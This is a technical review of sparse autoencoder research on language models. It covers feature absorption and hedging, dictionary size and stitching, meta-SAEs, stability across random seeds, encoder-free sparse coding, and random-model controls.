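A latent may detect a concept well and still carry part of another. Bussmann and colleagues used two tests of how well a dictionary separates known concepts. In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as texts in which the nurses are always women, then turn off the latents most closely linked to gender. If these latents represent gender alone, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. In Targeted Probe Perturbation, they turn off the latents for one class of text and check the probes for all classes. Only the probe for that class should lose accuracy.

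Matryoshka scored considerably higher than the other designs on both tests, but these are the two scores that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using, so they add little to the case for the method. The directions of the latents give some independent support. Latents in Matryoshka dictionaries were less similar to their nearest neighbours than those in other designs, which suggests that fewer latents share a concept.

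Chanin and colleagues edited first letters more directly, by turning off the latent for a word's true letter and setting the latent for a random other letter to its usual activation. With the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, the new letter substantially replaced the old one on average, but some words changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce such failures, because turning off the latent for S can't remove the S that the latent for "short" carries.

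### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, its latents mix parts of correlated concepts. They call this feature hedging and trace it to the reconstruction term, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. A smaller dictionary makes hedging worse and a larger one makes absorption worse, so changing the size alone can't solve both.

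A dictionary with only one latent for the parent and child can illustrate hedging. A latent along the parent's direction, (1, 0), copies the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average error of 0.05. Tilting it to about (0.97, 0.23) makes the copy of the parent alone slightly worse but the copy of both together much better, so the average error falls to about 0.038. The tilted latent looks like the parent but contains some of the child, even on texts where the child is absent.

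This matters for Matryoshka SAEs because their first group of latents is itself a small dictionary. The nested loss that discourages absorption can therefore encourage hedging in that group, so *Feature Hedging* proposes an improved version of Matryoshka. It also argues that language-model SAEs almost certainly meet both conditions for hedging, and its authors suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs repeatedly perform worse than probes.

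Matryoshka dictionaries can still contain redundant latents, and different training runs may produce different ones. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a stable core. They scored the front latents by their estimated effect on Gemma-2-2B's predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total. They then copied the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, trained everything else from scratch, and repeated the selection. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds, and SAEs built around them did better than Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark scores. Because each round starts with the encoder directions from the round before, the 197 latents have been repeatedly useful, but a fresh search might not find them.

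## Small and large dictionaries compared

If a model has a fixed list of basic concepts, a large enough dictionary might contain all of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of the same model. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete, and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones). A latent can have one clear meaning without being atomic. For example, "red square" consists of "red" and "square".

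"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents from one dictionary to another, a method called stitching. It tests atomicity by training a second SAE on the directions of the first.

### Stitching

Most of the experiments used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8, with dictionaries that doubled in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared larger dictionaries with smaller ones.

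1. Take a latent from the larger dictionary and find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. Add the latent to the smaller dictionary, keeping its own direction and activation, and measure the reconstruction error again.
3. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Leask and colleagues call this a novel latent.
4. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represents that information. The researchers call this a reconstruction latent and swap it for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

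Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the smaller dictionary has only the direction (1, 0). Its copy is (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 makes the copy exact, so this latent is novel. Adding instead a second latent with direction (1, 0) and activation 2 changes the copy to (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the copy now includes the same component twice. Replacing the original latent with the new one brings the error back to 1.

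The researchers could not test every combination of latents, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann, Leask and colleagues (2024), calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it is close to the point where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it. That point was lower for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so the researchers used 0.4. Because the thresholds differ, the shares of novel latents in the two models are not comparable.

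Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that overall, about 35% of latents in larger dictionaries are novel. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% difference between the two dictionaries.

One of the novel latents is active on "make sure". The nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Both dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately when this latent is active than on other text, but the error rises by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a similarity of 0.99.

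The researchers then turned each dictionary into the next larger one, going from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings. For each doubling, they first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then swapped groups of similar latents, which lowered it on average. Both steps improved the copy on average. A larger dictionary therefore uses some of its extra latents for information that the smaller one lacked, and others to represent the same information with fewer active latents.

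Adding novel latents without the swaps can produce very accurate copies. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a stitched dictionary of about 40,000 latents that had a lower error than the ordinary one with 98,304. But L0 also grew. A stitched dictionary with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary one of similar size, so much of the improvement may come from the extra active latents.

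### Would a larger dictionary be complete?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic units. The stitching results support the narrower claim that the smaller dictionary in each pair was incomplete.

The researchers found novel latents at every dictionary size they tested, but this doesn't show that no size would be enough. If the layer had exactly a million concepts, every dictionary in the experiment would be too small to hold them and each doubling would add novel latents, yet a dictionary with a million latents could be complete. The error was also still falling at the largest sizes, although more slowly. The first doubling reduced it from 2.72 to 2.22 and the last from 1.21 to 1.14.

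Some latents may also count as novel only because two training runs gave different results. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries of the same size, and 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. The other 6% would count as novel without any increase in size, far fewer than the 43% in the comparison above. The problem may be worse for other dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that only 30% of latents were shared across random seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

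A low similarity doesn't prove that a latent represents something new, either. An equal mixture of three directions at right angles has a similarity of 0.58 to each of them, so it would fall below the threshold even if the smaller dictionary had all three. The change in error when a latent is added to the smaller dictionary is better evidence. If that dictionary already represented the three parts correctly, adding the mixture would count them twice and make the copy worse. Adding latents below the threshold almost always made it better.

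### Meta-SAEs

Some latents in the larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in the smaller one, which is the opposite of feature splitting. Leask and colleagues took this to suggest that larger dictionaries combine simpler units.

They illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary with nine can have one for every coloured shape, so a blue square needs only one. As with "red square", training favours the combined latents, although they are less basic and add no information.

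To look for such combinations in GPT-2 Small, the researchers trained what they call a meta-SAE. Its training data consists of the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of the model's activations. It learns to rebuild each direction $d_i$ from a few entries of a new, shorter list:

$$d_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij} u_j$$

Each $u_j$ is the direction of a meta-latent, and $a_{ij}$ is its strength in latent $i$. Most $a_{ij}$ are zero. The researchers used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction.

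A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Most decompositions seem to make at least some sense. For 1,000 random latents, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of the active meta-latents and tried to pick the original latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, though. The four wrong descriptions came from random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough to pick the right one.

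The meta-latents explain 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, much more than chance would give, so the directions clearly share a lot of structure. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction (our calculation).

The researchers also replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from ordinary dictionaries of a similar size and retrained the encoder, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents in a large dictionary are close to combinations of latents in a small one, and that the units in a larger dictionary need not be more basic.

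### Does the model use the parts?

A meta-SAE describes a dictionary and is trained without intervening on the language model. The decomposition of the Einstein latent shows that its direction is close to a sum of other directions, but the model might not use those parts separately. It could represent Einstein by a direction near those of other scientists and Germans and always respond to that direction as a whole. Experimenters could test this by removing the "German" part and checking whether only answers about nationality change.

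Through feature absorption, an Einstein latent might combine "scientist" and "German" with a direction that the model uses for Einstein alone. The meta-SAE has only 2,304 entries, too few for every person to have one, so it would find the shared parts and leave the Einstein direction unexplained. Einstein could then be a basic concept for the model even though the latent for him is a mixture.

Meta-latents may not be atomic either, because the meta-SAE is also limited to few active entries, which favors combining concepts. The results are good evidence that a latent in a large dictionary can be a combination, but weak evidence about which units are basic in the model.

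### A theory in which atomic concepts exist

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take a more optimistic view of large dictionaries. They assume that a model's representation of a text is exactly a weighted sum of concept directions, as in the superposition hypothesis, with $M$ concepts in total and at most $K$ present in any text. They call these concepts atomic because of a theorem about dictionaries that reproduce the representations exactly. Every such dictionary needs at least $K$ latents for some texts, and one with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ for some texts. The only dictionary with $M$ latents that never uses more than $K$ for a text is the original set of concepts. By atomic, they mean that a concept belongs to this uniquely efficient dictionary, whereas Leask and colleagues mean that a unit cannot be divided.

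The dictionary of coloured shapes uses one active latent where the six basic concepts need two. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires every combination of $K$ concepts to occur, with strengths that vary freely. In the example, red and blue never occur together, and a single latent for "blue square" gives an exact copy only if blueness and squareness keep the same ratio. The theorem's conditions therefore exclude the regularities that make combined latents efficient, and it is unclear how far language meets those conditions.

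A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small and copy the representations only approximately. It needs less variety: each concept must sometimes occur without any given other one, though strengths must still vary. If the SAE has the right L0 and a nearly optimal error, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every concept whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

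where the concepts are numbered from most to least frequent and $C$ is a constant. A concept must be common compared with everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the guarantee covers more concepts. It is a weak guarantee, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If frequency falls with the square of a concept's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover twice as many concepts.

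The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents. It also predicts that general concepts lost through splitting will return in very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

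- Of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a threshold of 0.7. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 60% and 66%.
- Pairs of dictionaries from different training data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.
- On three sets of nested categories (letter prefixes, places and species), latents on average detected both general and specific categories best in the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

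The letter A is the clearest example of a concept that disappears and returns. For each dictionary, the table shows the share of inputs with a given beginning that activate the latent for A.

| Beginning of the input | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern with an analogy to molecules, which are combinations of atoms. Suppose the basic concepts are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one latent, an SAE learns mostly "pet", with a little of the other two mixed in. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn the concepts separately if L0 is high enough for both "pet" and "dog" to be active on a text about dogs.

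The smaller dictionaries had an L0 of 32, and the two largest had an L0 of 128. When the researchers gave the smaller ones the same L0 as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from an L0 that is too low, not from the size of the dictionary.

This could also explain part of what Leask and colleagues found. All their GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 between 35 and 44, even though the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. If the right L0 is much higher, training strongly favored combining concepts in their larger dictionaries. Training a meta-SAE on a large dictionary with a higher L0 would help to settle this. If the dictionary's latents still broke down into readable parts, a low L0 would not be the explanation.

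The persistence results don't show that the shared latents are atomic. Two searches may learn the same combined latent because they use the same method on similar data, and a threshold of 0.7 lets many mixtures count as matches. For example, one latent in the 2,048-entry dictionary has a weight of 0.85 on "ab" and 0.36 on "a", so it would match a pure "ab" latent in a larger dictionary. Comparing dictionaries from different data is a better test, because combinations that depend on one dataset should not reappear in another. In that test, at least 41% of the directions had no match.

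Peng and colleagues also use the latents of their largest dictionary in place of the atoms when they break down the smaller dictionaries, but those latents may themselves be combinations that a still larger dictionary would separate. They have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream of a language model, which Leask and colleagues studied.

### Choosing a size

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task and trying several sizes. They tested how well the single best latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could classify texts in eight datasets, for example by language or, for product reviews, by sentiment. The best size depended on the dataset, and accuracy did not consistently rise or fall as the dictionary grew. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the best size in advance, and that they did not test very large dictionaries such as those for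 Claude 3 Sonnet.

Peng and colleagues instead expect larger dictionaries to recover more concepts, and more stable ones, both general and specific, as long as L0 is suitable. Trying several sizes is still safer for a researcher with a particular task, because nobody has shown that the large dictionaries' advantage extends to language models' internal activations. The A example suggests varying L0 as well, since a dictionary that seems to be the wrong size may just have too few active latents.

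## The same data with different random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training with. Researchers can run the search twice with the same language model, texts and settings, changing only the seed. Any difference between the two dictionaries then comes from the starting weights. If the model's concepts alone determined the result, both runs would find the same latents in a different order.

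Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B. They studied this overlap most closely in the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the model's sixth MLP. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

### Matching latents between two runs

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to decide which latents correspond. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several latents can be paired with the same one. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.2 to B2. The simple rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with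 1.1 for the other one-to-one pairing.

Paulo and Belrose ran this algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since most latents were paired with their nearest neighbour.

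Training more SAEs with new seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unmatched latents are readable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the latents and scored each description by how well it separated texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. Latents that recurred in more runs had better scores on average, but some unmatched ones scored very well. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. The researchers picked this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical,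 but it shows that a single run can miss a readable latent.

They attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima. Training moves downhill from wherever it starts, so different seeds can lead to different minima. They had still expected the minima to share more latents.

The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose point out that higher figures, such as the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2, came from smaller dictionaries that used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. They also found more overlap with ReLU and L1 than with TopK. In their tests on Pythia, overlap fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active, and rose when they trained for longer.

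### A stability score for each latent

A comparison of two runs can't distinguish a latent that usually recurs from one that almost never does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They chose one as the anchor and computed how often each of its latents reappeared in the other 95:

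$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if run $k$ has a similar direction and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs scores 0.8. The researchers call a latent stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if at most 0.05.

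Most latents were near one end of the scale, with an average of about 0.75. This result is more encouraging than the one from Pythia, but the rule is also easier to satisfy because it compares only decoder directions. The two teams also searched different places in different models.

The table shows results for several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

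| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU dictionaries are far more stable than TopK dictionaries with about the same number of active latents, but they reconstruct their input less accurately. The lower accuracy doesn't fully account for their stability, because a ReLU dictionary with 91 active latents explains nearly as much variance as a TopK dictionary with 32 and still has more stable latents.

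The effect of dictionary size on stability varied. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of latents in TopK dictionaries, the share of stable latents rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M but fell from 56% to 48% at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

### How much unstable latents matter

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. Typical descriptions mention words that begin with "Tor" or contain "wr", whereas stable latents respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to words related to peace. Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

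To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a random set of stable latents from the reconstruction or four times as many unstable ones, to allow for unstable latents being active less often. They then measured how much explained variance fell and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Removing the stable latents worsened both measures far more than removing the unstable ones, which had only a small effect.

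Stable latents therefore account for most of the dictionary's contribution to reconstruction and prediction. But both measures are averages, which provide little information about rare concepts, and unstable latents are active on a mean of only 0.18% of tokens.

### One plane, many sets of directions

If a latent does not reappear in the other dictionary, that dictionary may lack the information the latent represents, or it may contain the same information but divide it up differently. For example, many different pairs of directions can describe the same plane.

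For example, the pair of directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the same plane as the pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The point (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1). It is also about 2.83 times (0.71, 0.71) plus 1.41 times (0.71, −0.71). Each pair reproduces the point exactly, with two active latents.

Latents can't have negative activations, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct any point exactly with at most two active latents, and so can directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. But each direction in one set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest neighbours in the other, so none would count as a match. If two runs ended with these sets, all six latents would look unstable even though both runs had found the same plane.

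The data sometimes determine which set is right. If all activations in the plane lay along the directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the set with those directions would need one active latent per token and the other set would need two, so training would favour the first. The choice is ambiguous when the activations are spread around the plane, or when the plane holds so many concepts that the dictionary can't separate them.

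Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight concepts. Latents for the 80 separate concepts recurred almost every time, but those for concepts in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The runs still agreed on the plane much better than expected by chance.

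They looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. Unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable latents in other runs as in their own. A classifier trained to pick out the unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on another.

This is good evidence that the unstable latents come from a shared region and are not random noise. By the researchers' measure, though, the region has far more dimensions than a plane, equivalent to about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. They acknowledge that the artificial example shows one way instability can arise, and that other unstable latents may have other causes.

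### Does more data help?

More training data makes runs agree more, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but at a slowing rate. If part of the instability comes from regions that can be divided in several equally good ways, extra data of the same kind would not remove that part.

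Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same rule for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner by encoder and decoder | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner by encoder and decoder | ReLU, shared |
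|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

When two latents are matched by both measures, this is weak evidence that they have the same meaning. In one such pair, with a similarity below 0.2, one latent was for the word "average" and the other was for mathematical formatting.

Reconstruction became good long before the latents matched. With 25 or 50 million tokens, it was generally very close to that of the reference. Other scores, such as absorption and description scores, rose and fell with no clear trend. A researcher who judged the dictionary by its reconstruction could therefore stop training while most of its latents would still change.

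These figures compare short runs with one long run, so they don't show how many latents two long runs with different seeds would share. The true overlap between seeds may be lower than the table suggests, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

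Dictionaries trained from the same seed can look more alike than dictionaries trained from different seeds. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release began with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models.

### Sparse coding without an encoder

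Some researchers have changed the search to make its results more consistent. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of the inconsistency comes from the encoder, which has to compute all the latents' activations in one step. It can easily get these activations wrong when directions overlap.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0). An encoder that uses the same directions computes 1 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the code (0.9, 0.5), which decodes to (1.2, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). The second latent is active only because its direction overlaps with the first. A trained encoder can correct some of these errors by using different directions from the decoder, but it can't do so for every combination of latents in a crowded dictionary.

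Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem for every activation:

1. Start with all latents at zero and adjust their activations repeatedly to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. In the example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, this ends at (0.9, 0), so the false second latent is gone.
2. Keep the set of active latents fixed and adjust their strengths without the penalty. This corrects the shrinkage and gives (1, 0).
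3. Hold these activations fixed and update the dictionary to improve the copy, with an added penalty when latents that are active together have very similar directions.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 60 concepts present at a time. It recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some concepts were much rarer than others. Six SAE designs did much worse when there were many concepts or when the concepts' frequencies were very uneven.

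They also replaced the encoder of trained SAEs with sparse coding and left the dictionary unchanged. For a ReLU SAE that had learned 3,072 concepts almost perfectly, the correlation between its activations and the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 concepts, the SAE's dictionary was mostly wrong, and the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. Sparse coding applied only after training can't fix a bad dictionary, so the method has to use it throughout training.

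The concepts in this data occurred independently of one another, so the results don't show whether sparse coding would separate concepts that tend to occur together, such as "red" and "square".

For language models, the researchers trained each dictionary with three seeds, which here also changed the order of the data. The table shows averages over three dictionary sizes and three levels of L0. Similarity compares the directions of matched latents, and correlation compares their activations.

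| | Pythia-160M, similarity | Pythia-160M, correlation | GPT-2, similarity | GPT-2, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| BatchTopK | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| ConSDL | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

ConSDL clearly improves on TopK, but it improves less on the ReLU design, which reached a correlation of 0.76 on Pythia. ConSDL is also slower. With 12,288 latents for Pythia, a training step took about ten times as long per token as with TopK, and computing the activations afterwards took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

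### Duplicate latents

The penalty on similar latents is meant to prevent the many near-duplicates that sparse coding otherwise produces. Choi and colleagues grouped latents to find these duplicates, requiring every pair in a group to have a similarity above a threshold. Without the penalty, keeping one latent per group at a threshold of 0.6 removed 41% of the dictionary for CLIP, an image model, and 29% for Pythia-160M. With the penalty, they found almost no duplicates.

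Duplicate latents can inflate the measured consistency between seeds. Suppose that 60 of a dictionary's 100 latents have a similarity of 0.9 to their partners in another run, and the other 40 have a similarity of 0.3. The average is 0.66. If 20 of the poorly matched latents in each run were replaced by copies of well-matched ones, the average would rise to 0.78, even though both dictionaries would contain fewer distinct latents.

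In the experiment, the average similarity between runs without the penalty was 0.85 for CLIP and 0.84 for Pythia. After the researchers deleted near-duplicates, it fell to 0.78 and 0.79, no better than the 0.78 and 0.81 that the method achieved with the penalty. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

The number of duplicates depends on the similarity threshold. A similarity of 0.6 means two directions are 53 degrees apart, and some pairs that close may represent related but different concepts. At stricter thresholds, the researchers deleted fewer latents and the scores fell less. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries had few duplicates by this measure, while ReLU dictionaries had more. Duplicates could explain part of the ReLU design's high stability, but probably not most of it, since on average about 94% of ReLU latents were neither duplicated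 nor dead.

### Dictionaries built from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues make the dictionary more consistent by combining runs. They pool the latents from several SAEs, keep one from each set of near-duplicates, and start a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. It was also slightly better at classifying texts with a single latent, and its latents had better descriptions.

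A handful of source runs is enough to make most of the selected latents stable, but those runs still take compute. During the brief training, some of the selected latents drifted towards less stable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

Other attempts have been less successful on text. Giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little reduced instability but made the SAE's copy of the activations much less accurate. Archetypal SAEs, which tie every latent to typical activations, were developed for image models, and neither Gerasimov and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues could get them to work well enough on text for a fair comparison.

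### Should researchers aim for consistency?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds should learn consistent features. The case for consistency is strong when a finding concerns individual latents. If one team reports that a latent matters for a model's answers and another team can't find it by repeating the search, the second team can't easily check the finding.

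Researchers can also measure consistency on a real model, where they have no list of true concepts. On the artificial data in *Beyond SAEs*, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds were also closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Choi and colleagues therefore consider consistency a useful additional measure, but they say it doesn't by itself show that a search has recovered the true concepts.

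A wrong latent can recur in every run if training rewards it, as with the combined latent for "red square". The artificial data behind those high correlations had no concepts that tend to occur together, so it left out the cases where consistency is most likely to be misleading. PCA also gives essentially the same directions every time, but Huben and colleagues found them much harder to interpret than latents in the early layers of Pythia.

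Choosing settings that make latents more consistent across seeds could make a dictionary worse. In the GPT-2 experiments, lowering L0 from 80 to 32 active latents raised the share of stable latents in a TopK dictionary from 50% to 62%. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix concepts when L0 is too low. Matryoshka dictionaries had far less absorption in the first-letter tests, but they were the least consistent of the four designs in the table above.

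A latent can be useful even if it doesn't recur across runs. A lawyer searching for Supreme Court citations could use the latent for country abbreviations even if no other run had found it. When Choi and colleagues used single latents to classify texts in 113 tasks, ConSDL did about as well as TopK, so its greater consistency brought no clear advantage on those tasks. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as a practical way to divide up the activations than as a complete list of what the model uses.

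Consistency therefore matters most when researchers make claims about the model itself. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable latents are across seeds and presenting a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition. The language model is the same across seeds, so a latent that appears in only one run needs other evidence before researchers treat it as one of the model's own concepts. So does a latent that appears in every run, because the runs share a training objective and its biases.

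## Random models and random dictionaries as controls

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, how readable its latents are, and how well the latents work for classifying texts or editing the model's answers. A null test computes one of these scores in a case where the search had nothing meaningful to find, or no way to learn it. If the score is still high, a high score elsewhere doesn't show that the latents are faithful to the model.

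A failed null test is a reason to doubt the score, but it is weak evidence about the dictionary. If people who have never studied French can pass a French exam, passing it doesn't show that someone knows French, though the students who did study may still have learned it.

Researchers can randomise the language model to test whether a score depends on anything the model learned, or randomise the dictionary to test whether it depends on what the search learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the two controls as tests of different sources of apparent readability.

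### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) searched Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for interpretable concepts, comparing five versions of each model. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

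| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own random values from before training | The same |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random values with the mean and variance of the trained ones | The same |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Trained | Random values with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Noise control | A fresh random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

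In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector, so the researchers expected descriptions of its latents to do no better than guessing.

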